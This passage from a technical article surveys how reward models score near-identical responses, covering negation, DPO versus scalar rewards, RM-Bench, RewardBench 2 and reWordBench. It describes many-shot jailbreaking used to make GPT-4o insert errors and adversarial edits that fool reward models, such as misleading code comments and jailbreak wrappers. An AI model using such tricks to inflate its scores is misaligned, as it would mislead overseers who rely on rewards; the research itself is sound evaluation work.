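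To test this account, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onward so that each token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by as much as 20.7 points, to between 64.2 and 68.7%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use whichever starting layer worked best for each model.

Newer models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked negated versions. When a model had answered the original correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37 to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. A model might treat an odd question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typo, which could explain some of the repetition.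 That probably doesn't explain why repetition was more common when the models were more confident in their original answers.

Yoon and colleagues also traced how negation affects the answer. They replaced parts of the computation for one prompt with the corresponding parts from its partner and measured how the answers changed. The direct route from "not" to the last token had little effect. Most of the influence passed through other words, such as "the capital of", in early layers and reached the last token in the middle layers. There it shifted the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting this shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

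A third study suggests that the direction represents the meaning of negation and not just the word "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction by averaging the difference between a model's states for negative and positive versions of the same sentences. It then added this direction to the model's states, or subtracted it, while the model translated new sentences. Adding a direction computed from English sentences made 87 to 99% of positive English sentences come out negative, and subtracting it made 77 to 95% of negative ones come out positive, depending on the model. Random directions almost never had this effect. The models had translated 44 of the negative Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling" instead of "not", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 68.2% of these too.

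A reward model usually starts from a language model like these, so it probably starts with similar machinery for negation. A new head replaces the part that predicts words, and preference training changes the layers, which may or may not weaken the late-layer shortcuts. If adding or removing "not" barely changes the score, the reward model's states probably still changed somewhere, judging by the language model results. The more likely problem is that the change was too weak at the last token or that the head gave it little weight.

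### Words that raise or lower the score themselves

An antonym usually changes a sentence's emotional tone as well as its meaning. "Safe" is pleasant and "deadly" is unpleasant, so a scorer that responds only to tone could appear to distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, measured the effect of single words directly. They gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the whole response. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One of the ten was the Llama 3.1 companion to the cat scorer.

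The researchers compared these scores with published lists of words that experts had rated positive or negative. Positive words scored higher, as they should for this question. One small Gemma model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "killers" at −9.31. It scored "miraculous" at 3.875 and "miracle" at 3.859, although only "miracle" is a grammatical answer to the question.

With a prompt for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher instead, so the scores depended on the prompt as well as the word. But the prompts themselves contained emotional words, so a scorer could get both kinds of prompt right by matching "worst" with other unpleasant words.

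A crossed antonym test keeps a scorer from passing just by favouring pleasant words, but only if the prompts are neutral. "Can people eat death caps?" and "Can people eat button mushrooms?" would work. "Which mushroom is the most dangerous?" would be unsuitable, because the word "dangerous" could raise the score of an unpleasant response even if the scorer had no information about mushrooms.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. All ten models showed this effect when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, but that could be because pleasant words are more common in English. When Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect was still clear in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the reward models inherited this tendency from the language models they were trained from. An edit that changes a fact by replacing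 a well-known name with an obscure one could therefore lower the score just because the new name is rarer.

All of these responses were one word long. In a full sentence, a single word's tone or frequency might matter much less.

### Scalar rewards and DPO rewards

In a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a changed word has a shorter route to the score. Such a model has no head that produces a score. Its reward is *implicit* in the probabilities it gives to text:

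r(x, y) = β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the probability of the response under the trained model, π_ref is its probability under a reference model (normally the same model before preference training), and β is a fixed positive number. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum with one term per token. For two responses that first differ at token m, the terms before m cancel:

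gap = β · (difference at token m + differences at later tokens)

The edited word has its own term in this sum, so its effect doesn't have to carry through to the last token. The model computes the probabilities of both words from the same preceding text, so the states don't have to differ first either. The invented figures below show one word's contribution.

| | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
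|---|---|---|---|
| "superposition" | 80% | 60% | 0.29 |
| "entanglement" | 5% | 10% | −0.69 |

With β = 0.1, the word contributes 0.1 × (0.29 + 0.69), or about 0.10, to the gap. Later words can add to or subtract from this, since their probabilities depend on which word came before.

Without the reference model, the contribution would be 0.1 × ln(80/5), or about 0.28. Most of that is because "superposition" was already six times as likely as "entanglement" before preference training. Dividing by the reference probabilities removes that existing difference and leaves only what the training changed.

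Liu and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare scalar models with DPO models, scoring the DPO models with and without the reference model. Other researchers had trained the 13-billion-parameter models, one DPO and one scalar for each of four preference datasets. With the reference model, the DPO model scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than the scalar model on all four datasets. Without it, the same DPO models scored 6.3 to 14.2 points lower than before and fell below the scalar models.

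Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO's advantage comes from the reference model. The drop when that model is removed shows that a DPO reward needs it, as expected from the formula, but doesn't explain why the complete DPO reward did better than a scalar score.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained scalar and DPO reward models from the same language models on the same data. In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training favoured four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model then ranked these responses perfectly under new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the scalar models still ranked every pair correctly, but the DPO models ranked only about 2% correctly.

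A result of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the DPO models had learned something that systematically reversed the paraphrases. Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the score of a response the model hasn't seen. For a scalar model in which only the head changes, the result is:

change in score = (positive number) × h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The new response's score rises if its final state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Language models tend to give similar states to sentences with similar meanings, so what the head learns from a response applies to paraphrases of it too. The formula also shows that the head builds up weight only in directions where the chosen and rejected responses in the training data differ consistently, so it gives no weight to other differences.

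The corresponding formula for DPO has an additional factor for each pair of tokens. The factor is positive if the tokens are the same, so similar contexts raise the new response's score. If they are different words that would fit equally well in the same place, the factor is likely to be negative and the score can fall, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of its alternatives, including its synonyms.

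Razin and colleagues also ruled out the popular explanation that DPO models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. The DPO models recognised 99.3% of new cases correctly, compared with 98.0% for the scalar models, but produced no correct routes.

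The results from all three groups are easier to compare side by side.

| Test | Scalar | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, with reference model (Liu and colleagues) | 52.2–60.1% | 57.5–62.1% |
| RM-Bench, without reference model (Liu and colleagues) | 52.2–60.1% | 44.6–54.4% |
| New pairs from the chat training collection (Razin and colleagues) | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated (Razin and colleagues) | 66.5% | 60.2% |
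| Mathematics and code after training on chat (Razin and colleagues) | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| New pairs from the training collection (Nikulkov) | 83.9–93.5% | 78.2–84.4% |

The row for mathematics and code probably explains much of the conflict. Scalar models did better when the test resembled the training data, and DPO models did better when the subject changed. The models that Liu and colleagues compared were trained on chat conversations and question-and-answer posts, but mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench average. RM-Bench is therefore closer to the test where Razin and colleagues also found DPO ahead. They don't have a full explanation for that advantage, and it disappeared when they trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, where both kinds of model scored just above 50%.

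The RM-Bench average also includes pairs where the wrong response is longer or better formatted, so a model that responds less to style could get a higher average without being better at detecting wrong content. The reference model may also matter less than the RM-Bench drop suggests, because Liu and colleagues removed it from models that had been trained to use it. Razin and colleagues found that it didn't explain the difference between the two kinds of model in their experiments.

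Nikulkov's DPO models were clearly better than his standard ones at scoring partial responses. Halfway through the responses, they ranked 73.6 to 79.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 48.0 to 60.1% for the standard models. A DPO reward is a sum over tokens, so the sum up to any point is already a usable score.

None of these comparisons isolates one-word edits. DPO's direct route should help when the edit involves words that were common in the preference data, but its dependence on exact words should hurt when the edit involves rare names or unfamiliar phrasing. That dependence could also make DPO scores change more after harmless rewording, so a larger gap after a reversal wouldn't by itself mean that DPO responds better to content. A fair comparison of the two kinds of model would require the normalised gap, which accounts for sensitivity to harmless rewording.

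### Finding the cause of a failed pair

When a reward model scores the wrong response as high as the right one, the easiest thing to check is the label. The next check is a crossed test, which can show whether the model's preference for one word is hiding its response to content.

If the gap is close to zero under both prompts, the tester can add the fact to the prompt. If a clear gap then appears, the model probably lacked that information. If there is still no gap, the problem is in how the model processes the response, and the tester needs access to the model's internal states.

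A tester can check whether the last token's state contains the difference by collecting these states for many responses and training a new linear classifier to tell right responses from wrong ones. Each response should appear under two prompts, one that makes it right and one that makes it wrong, so that the classifier can't succeed by relying on particular words. The tester then tries the classifier on new pairs, because a classifier with thousands of inputs can easily fit a small training set by chance.

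If a classifier ranked 95% of new pairs correctly while the reward model ranked only 55% correctly, that would show that the states contain the information but the head gives it too little weight. Retraining the head alone might then fix the problem. If the classifier also does no better than guessing, a linear head can't use the states to separate right from wrong, and the layers below need to change. This last test can diagnose a type of edit but not a single pair.

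| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad label | Ask people who haven't seen the label to judge both responses, or run both versions if they are code | The judges disagree or accept both responses, or both programs work |
| Word preference outweighs content | Score both responses under a second prompt that reverses which is right | The same response wins both times, but by less when it is wrong |
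| Missing knowledge | State the fact in the prompt | A clear gap appears only when the prompt contains the fact |
| States that do not separate | With the fact in the prompt, train a linear classifier on last-token states | The classifier does no better than guessing on new pairs |
| A head that ignores the difference | Train the same classifier and compare it with the reward model | The classifier ranks new pairs well and the reward model does not |

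## What tests on near-identical responses have found

Other trained scorers besides reward models can also miss a reversed meaning. Researchers in translation and summarisation use *learned metrics*, models that score how well a program's output matches a text written by a person. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, found that such metrics responded too weakly to negation. They wrote a rule-based program that negates sentences, used it to build a data set and trained one metric, BLEURT, further on that data. The new version responded to negation much more strongly and did about as well as before on other kinds of change.

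A learned metric has a correct text to compare with, so missing knowledge can't explain why it accepts a negated sentence. But a reward model usually has only the prompt and the response, so it could make the same error because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

Some early reward models detected reversals well. For *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models to score summaries of Reddit posts. They swapped the roles of the people in a set of summaries to reverse their meaning. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the original above the swapped version 97.2% of the time, and one with 1.3 billion did 92.9% of the time.

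In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues also asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model preferred the improved version in 82.8% of cases, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the improved version in only 62.6% of cases, compared with 76.4% for people, because it also favored longer summaries.

The role-swap result is encouraging, but the test was easy in that the prompt contained the whole post. A reward model could compare the summary with the post without having learned any facts beforehand. Swapped roles can also make a summary read oddly, which may have lowered some scores.

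### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

RM-Bench, the source of the cat answers, is less useful here because a reward model can judge the answers to many of its prompts only if it already knows the facts. It covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, but only the chat pairs come from editing errors into correct answers.

Liu and colleagues used *many-shot jailbreaking* to make GPT-4o put errors into its own chat answers. This technique fills a prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. Each of the 23 examples contains a correct sentence, a description of an error, the corrupted sentence and the word or words that make it wrong. In one, Isaac Newton replaces Albert Einstein as the originator of the theory of relativity. In another, the Amazon rainforest covers parts of Brazil and Mexico instead of Brazil and Peru.

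The six examples that Liu and colleagues print all replace or add facts, and none uses negation or an antonym. Some make more than one change. For example, a sentence about the Chinese city of Changchun gets the wrong province and has "winter sports" changed to "spring sports". Most of the chat pairs therefore probably differ by a replaced fact, and some differ by more than one word.

Each mathematics or code pair instead contains two separate GPT-4o answers to the same prompt. In one code example, the task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in `round` function, which doesn't follow that rule. The right answer handles halves separately and is several lines longer, so the two programs are far from identical.

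The two responses in each safety pair differ the most. For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as one about bombing an enemy base in a video game, the right response is an answer and the wrong one is a refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, the right response is a refusal by GPT-4o and the wrong one is a harmful answer by a different, uncensored model. A reward model can rank these pairs correctly without detecting any small error.

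### Three styles and nine comparisons

Liu and colleagues' original answers, which are detailed and use Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type, serve as the most elaborate version. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which form nine pairs.

| | Concise wrong answer | Detailed wrong answer | Formatted wrong answer |
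|---|---|---|---|
| Concise right answer | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed right answer | easy | normal | hard |
| Formatted right answer | easy | easy | normal |

*Normal accuracy* is the average over the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style, *easy accuracy* is the average over the three in which the right answer is more elaborate, and *hard accuracy* is the average over the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate.

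Answers can match in style without being near-identical. In another version of the Schrödinger's cat item, the concise answers again differ only in "superposition" and "entanglement". The detailed right answer gives the year 1935 and says Schrödinger was Austrian, while the detailed wrong answer leaves out both. A reward model could prefer the detailed right answer because it contains more information.

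Normal accuracy does not hold length completely fixed either. In chat, concise answers average 40 tokens whether right or wrong, but detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and right ones 351. With formatting, wrong answers average 489 tokens and right ones 423. A scorer that favours longer answers would be disadvantaged in two of the three normal chat comparisons. In mathematics, the average lengths of right and wrong answers differ by no more than four tokens in any style.

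The concise chat pairs are the part of RM-Bench closest to a one-word test. But Liu and colleagues don't report how many differ by exactly one word, and their results combine these pairs with the two longer styles.

### The 2024 results by domain

URM-LLaMa-3-8B, the reward model that scored the two cat answers almost equally, ranked 75.2% of chat pairs correctly when the styles matched. The cat pair was one example from that test. The model's accuracy dropped to 38.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

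The overall leader in 2024 was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Its results varied greatly between domains.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
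| All domains | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The safety results raise the overall figures considerably. Without them, the model averages 67.6% on normal accuracy and 31.0% on hard accuracy. The overall score of 74.7% therefore overstates the model's sensitivity to small errors.

Code was difficult for all 36 reward models that Liu and colleagues list. The models' normal accuracy ranged from 48.1 to 60.5% in code, 45.8 to 71.6% in mathematics and 45.4 to 82.7% in chat. The higher chat scores may reflect that judging a chat answer often takes one remembered fact, while judging a program or a proof can take many steps of reasoning. They don't necessarily mean that small edits are easier to detect than larger differences.

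The results almost certainly use 183 chat prompts, the count given in the text, rather than the 129 listed in the table of statistics. The Skywork model's normal chat accuracy, 79.96% before rounding, equals 439 correct comparisons out of 549, which is three times 183. No whole number of correct comparisons out of 387, three times 129, gives that percentage.

That is still a small sample, so differences of one or two points between models mean very little. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points if the three styles of a prompt count as one observation, and about 1.7 points if they count as three independent ones.

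Liu and colleagues also tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger Nvidia model that rates correctness and verbosity separately. Right answers got clearly higher correctness ratings than wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the ratings of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so rating correctness separately didn't solve the problem.

### High hard accuracy without content

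Liu and colleagues describe hard accuracy as a measure of whether a reward model values substance over style. It actually depends on both. Suppose that being right adds c to an answer's score and having a more elaborate style adds s. The average gaps in favour of the right answer are then:

easy gap = c + s

normal gap = c

hard gap = c − s

A strong preference for elaborate answers can make a scorer fail the hard comparisons even if it detects small errors, while a preference for plain answers (negative s) can let a scorer pass them even if it can't detect errors. Both patterns appear in the mathematics results.

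| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model trained on StackExchange votes | 85.8% | 51.2% | 15.9% |
| DPO model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences | 38.0% | 50.6% | 64.7% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 75.5% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

When styles are matched, the first two models do no better than chance. Yet their hard accuracies differ by almost 49 points because one scores elaborate answers higher and the other plain ones. On hard accuracy alone, the DPO model looks nearly as good as InternLM2-7B-Reward, the only one of the three with good evidence of responding to content.

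Reducing a reward model's style bias can also raise its hard accuracy without making it better at detecting errors. *Patterning in Practice* started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model that scored 87.6% on easy pairs, 70.6% on normal pairs and 42.4% on hard pairs. Retraining on the same preference pairs with different weights raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0. The new model relied less on style, but its accuracy on normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, fell by 1.5 points.

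The researchers calculated the weights from the model's losses on RM-Bench, so the gain in hard accuracy wasn't measured on independent data. A second set of weights, calculated separately for each domain, raised hard accuracy by 10.2 points and normal accuracy by 0.6. Nearly all the improvement again came in comparisons where the styles differed.

Normal accuracy is the more useful of the two figures for a question about one changed word. Results for the concise chat pairs alone would be even more useful.

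### Skywork-Reward-V2

The scores rose sharply in 2025. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The two best were both built on Llama 3.1 8B. One used 26 million selected preference pairs, and the other, an experimental version, added pairs from a discarded set with their labels reversed. The table lists each new reward model under the name of its base language model.

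| RM-Bench accuracy | Overall leader in 2024 | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, experimental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Normal | 74.7% | 78.0% | 85.7% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 54.8% | 70.1% | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| Average | 70.1% | 74.4% | 82.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% |

These models did much better when styles matched, unlike the debiased Gemma model. The experimental version made errors on 3.1% of normal comparisons, and the 2024 leader on 25.3%.

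Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't break these scores down by domain, but the average sets a lower limit on each. RM-Bench gives its four domains equal weight. Even if all the experimental model's errors were in chat, its error rate there would be four times the 3.1% average, or 12.4%. Its normal accuracy in chat is therefore at least about 87%, up from 80.0% for the 2024 leader. By the same reasoning, its hard accuracy in chat is at least 74%, up from 33.9%.

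Some of the difference between published scores comes from how researchers run the test. InternLM2-20B-Reward averages 68.3% in the original RM-Bench results and 72.1% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. A 3.8-point difference matters when comparing models with similar scores, but it can't explain a rise of more than 20 points.

### What the new models learned from

The training data came from more than 40 public collections, with 40 million preference pairs in total. Most contained text written by language models. The team selected pairs in two stages.

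In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of the data. They had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts, and have the code run when it depended on whether a program worked. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

The team trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, tested it on the pairs people had checked, and used its mistakes to choose what to label next. For a checked pair to which the reward model gave a probability p of the correct preference, the number of similar new pairs to retrieve was:

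k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Each pair that the reward model misranked led to eight new pairs, while a pair it ranked correctly with 90% probability led to one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs and concentrated the effort on comparisons that the reward model misranked or ranked with low confidence.

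In the second stage, software filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human checks. When the best reward model so far ranked a pair differently from its original label, language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-checked data alone and used it to filter out pairs whose labels looked wrong.

In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million unselected pairs barely improved the reward model, while adding selected pairs kept improving it. How people checked the data also affected the size of the improvement. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Data from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while data checked under the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2.

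Earlier reward models may have missed small errors partly because the people who labeled their training data missed them too. On comparisons with a fairly objective answer, people working without language models agreed with the checked labels only 81% of the time. An annotator who doesn't look up a date may choose the wrong answer because it reads well, and the reward model then learns to prefer such answers.

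But better data can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet their normal accuracies were 85.7% and 95.0%.

### Could the test have leaked into the training data?

A reward model could also score well because its training data included the test. RM-Bench takes its prompts from older public collections, so there is a real risk that a training set assembled from more than 40 public sources contains some of them.

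Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed any training example that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the first prompt of a benchmark item. By itself, this filter would miss any prompt shorter than that. "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" has only five words, and the safety prompts in RM-Bench average 13 tokens.

A later, stricter check searched the responses as well as the prompts for matching runs of 5 to 13 words or word pieces, and a language model examined the matches to separate real leaks from common phrases. The check found no further contamination. This makes widespread copying unlikely, but this kind of matching can't rule out training examples that ask the same question in different words or contain the same factual comparison.

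*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. The Skywork model trained on the 26 million selected pairs also ranked first on this benchmark, averaging 84.1%, while the 2024 leader on RM-Bench averaged 73.1%. The newer model therefore outscored the older one on both benchmarks, although the two differ too much for the gains to be compared directly.

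### Why 96.9% accuracy doesn't give the gap

A normal accuracy of 96.9% means the right answer usually gets the higher score, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap.

If the gaps across all pairs follow a bell curve, 74.7% accuracy means that the average gap is about 0.67 times their standard deviation, and 96.9% means about 1.87 times. The newer model would then separate the right answers better, relative to how much its gaps vary. This ratio doesn't show whether a typical gap is larger than the change from a harmless rewording. That requires the normalised gap, and the RM-Bench results contain no comparison with rewordings.

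RewardBench 2 includes a small test that does take the size of gaps into account. Its 102 *Ties* prompts have several equally correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A good reward model should give all the correct colours similar scores and score every wrong colour clearly lower. Part of the result depends on whether

lowest correct score − highest wrong score > highest correct score − lowest correct score

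If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.4 and "brown" 1.9, both correct colours rank above the wrong one. But the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.5) is smaller than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.6), so the model fails this part of the test. This comparison resembles the normalised gap, but it uses differences between correct answers instead of differences caused by rewording.

Results on Ties don't follow RM-Bench accuracy closely.

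| Reward model | RM-Bench normal accuracy | Ties score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.9% | 81.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 78.0% | 34.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 81.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, experimental | 96.9% | 83.9 |

The older 27-billion-parameter Gemma model makes several times as many errors on RM-Bench as the newer Llama models, but its Ties score is about the same. The smallest model does better than the Gemma model on RM-Bench but far worse on Ties. The Ties score reflects ranking accuracy as well as score gaps, but these results show that a large improvement on RM-Bench need not bring a similar improvement on a test that includes gaps.

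Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested their models on pairs in which they had removed personal information or replaced it with neutral placeholders. Accuracy stayed between 99.46 and 100%. This is weak evidence of stability under small edits, because the pairs came from the 40 million the team had collected for training, and the models may have seen many of them. The scores could also have changed a lot without changing which response ranked higher.

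### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark, contains some pairs that are closer to one-word edits than most pairs in RM-Bench. Its code pairs set a correct program against a version with a small bug, which might be a wrong operator, a wrong value or a missing step. Liu and colleagues drew their RM-Bench code prompts from the same kind of material but had GPT-4o write both answers, so the correct and incorrect programs match less closely.

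RewardBench groups the code pairs with mathematics in a reasoning category, and its overall score averages that category with chat, difficult chat and safety. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can detect small bugs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators also acknowledged that features unrelated to correctness may reveal the right answer in the reasoning pairs.

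RewardBench 2 is harder than the original benchmark, and models that led on the original scored at least 20 points lower on it. For each prompt, a reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones. It succeeds only if it gives the right one the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The responses to RewardBench 2's 475 factuality prompts include both errors that language models made naturally and errors that Malik and colleagues instructed them to make. Two language models judged each response, and the researchers kept a label only when both agreed. That removes many doubtful labels, but it may also remove subtle errors that one judge missed. Deliberate errors may also differ from natural ones, because a model instructed to make a mistake can produce a claim it would otherwise classify as false, while other models trained on similar text are likely to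 rate a natural mistake as plausible.

The experimental Skywork model scored 87.9% on factuality, compared with 69.9% for the model that led RM-Bench in 2024. These scores look low beside RM-Bench accuracy partly because a model must rank the right response above three wrong ones at once. The experimental model failed on 12.1% of prompts. Its average pairwise accuracy would be 96.0% if only one wrong response beat the right one in each failure, and 87.9% if all three did. The result is consistent with the high RM-Bench scores but doesn't confirm them.

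The *Focus* part of RewardBench 2 resembles Contrast Instructions. For each of its 495 prompts, a language model changed the prompt slightly and produced responses that no longer fitted the original. The cat scorer's Llama 3.1 companion chose the right response 97.6% of the time, and the Skywork model trained on the 26 million selected pairs chose it 98.4% of the time. The models that Shen and colleagues trained were close to chance on Contrast Instructions. The responses in Focus may be easier to tell apart, but the results show that later reward models can use the prompt to reject responses that don't fit it.

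Reward models remain weaker at judging whether a response follows exact instructions. RewardBench 2 tests this with prompts that might, for example, require an answer without the letter "u", so one word can make a response wrong. The same two models scored 45.0% and 66.3% on this part of the benchmark, and the experimental Skywork version reached 67.8%. These scores show that the large gains on RM-Bench haven't carried over fully to every kind of small error. But a low score doesn't mean a model is generally unable to detect a changed word, because these responses differ in many words and a transformer receives tokens instead of individual letters.

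RM-Bench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 don't report separate results for one-word reversals, so their scores can't show how often current reward models miss a "not" or an antonym. The role swaps from 2020 come closer to testing this because every edit was meant to reverse the meaning, but they involved much older models and could change more than one word.

A tester could get some evidence from RM-Bench by comparing its concise chat answers word by word and keeping the pairs that differ by only one word, but the sample would be small. If 60 of the 183 pairs qualified and a reward model ranked 80% of them correctly, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points. Judging by the published examples of how GPT-4o learned to insert errors, most of those pairs would replace facts rather than reverse meaning, so testing reversals would still require new pairs.

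## Telling a change of meaning from a change of wording

The normalised gap compares the reward gap after a one-word reversal with the effect of harmless rewording, because a large reward gap alone doesn't show that a reward model responds to meaning. A scorer that took 2 points off any altered response would score the original "Penguins cannot fly" above "Penguins can fly", but it would also take 2 points off the rewording "Penguins are unable to fly".

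A scorer therefore has to meet two requirements. Its score should fall clearly when an edit reverses the meaning and hardly change when an edit alters only the wording. These invented figures show the four possible results.

| Scorer | Drop after reversal | Drop after rewording | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | Meaning |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | Any edit |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither kind of edit |
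| D | 0.1 | 2.0 | Wording only |

Scorer D might simply give higher scores to common words. Changing "big" to "small" would then barely lower the score, while changing "big" to "sizeable" would lower it by 2 points.

A test made only of reversals can't separate scorer A from scorer B. On a test made only of rewordings, scorer C would get the same excellent marks for robustness as A, because it ignores every small edit, including edits that make an answer false.

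Subtracting the drop after rewording from the drop after reversal removes any fixed penalty for editing. The difference is 1.9 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1.9 for D.

### Accuracy after harmless changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how robust reward models are to changes of wording. They altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, then measured how far pairwise accuracy fell. They tested ten models near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024: seven scalar reward models and three language models that pick the better of two responses.

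Some of the changes follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks, appending a random web address or encoding the prompt by shifting every letter along the alphabet. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases by a language model, translation into Spanish and back, typing errors, and the deletion of one random word. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

| Change | Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
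|---|---|---|---|
| "# bad" after each line of the right program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| Harmful request placed inside a "jailbreak" prompt | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |
| Wrong program pasted after the end of the right one, and vice versa | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 15% |
| Right answer pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
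| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% |
| One random word deleted from the prompt and from each response | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 86% |

The biggest losses in accuracy came from deliberately misleading changes, so they are weak evidence about ordinary wording. The added comments don't affect what a program does, but they do describe its quality. When Wu and colleagues put "# bad" after every line of both programs, accuracy changed by about 7 points or less for eight of the ten models. Most of the loss therefore came from labelling the two programs differently.

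RewardBench's mathematics pairs let a reward model use formatting as a shortcut, because the right solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the Skywork model's accuracy by 22 points, so some of its original accuracy depended on the formatting. The swap did not lower InternLM2-20B-Reward's accuracy.

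Of these changes, paraphrasing is the closest to the rewordings in a one-word test. It lowered the accuracy of URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, the companion to the cat scorer, from 85% to 73%. Some of this drop may come from flaws in the paraphrases. A language model wrote them, with only small manual checks, and a loose paraphrase can blur a fine difference between two responses.

Wu and colleagues also found that some changes with little effect on a reward model's accuracy still moved its scores a great deal. They had chosen to measure rankings rather than scores because quotation marks around a response might justify a slightly lower score.

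### Checking that a shift isn't chance

An average score can also shift by chance, especially in a small test. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, provide a statistical check. For each test pair, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward gap into the probability of the right preference, once before the edit and once after. The fall in this probability is d, and they measure the size of the effect as:

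effect size = mean of d / standard deviation of d

If the edit had no systematic effect, each pair's probability would be as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random, over and over, and counts how often the flipped data show a fall at least as strong as the real one. If this happens c times in B rounds, then:

p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

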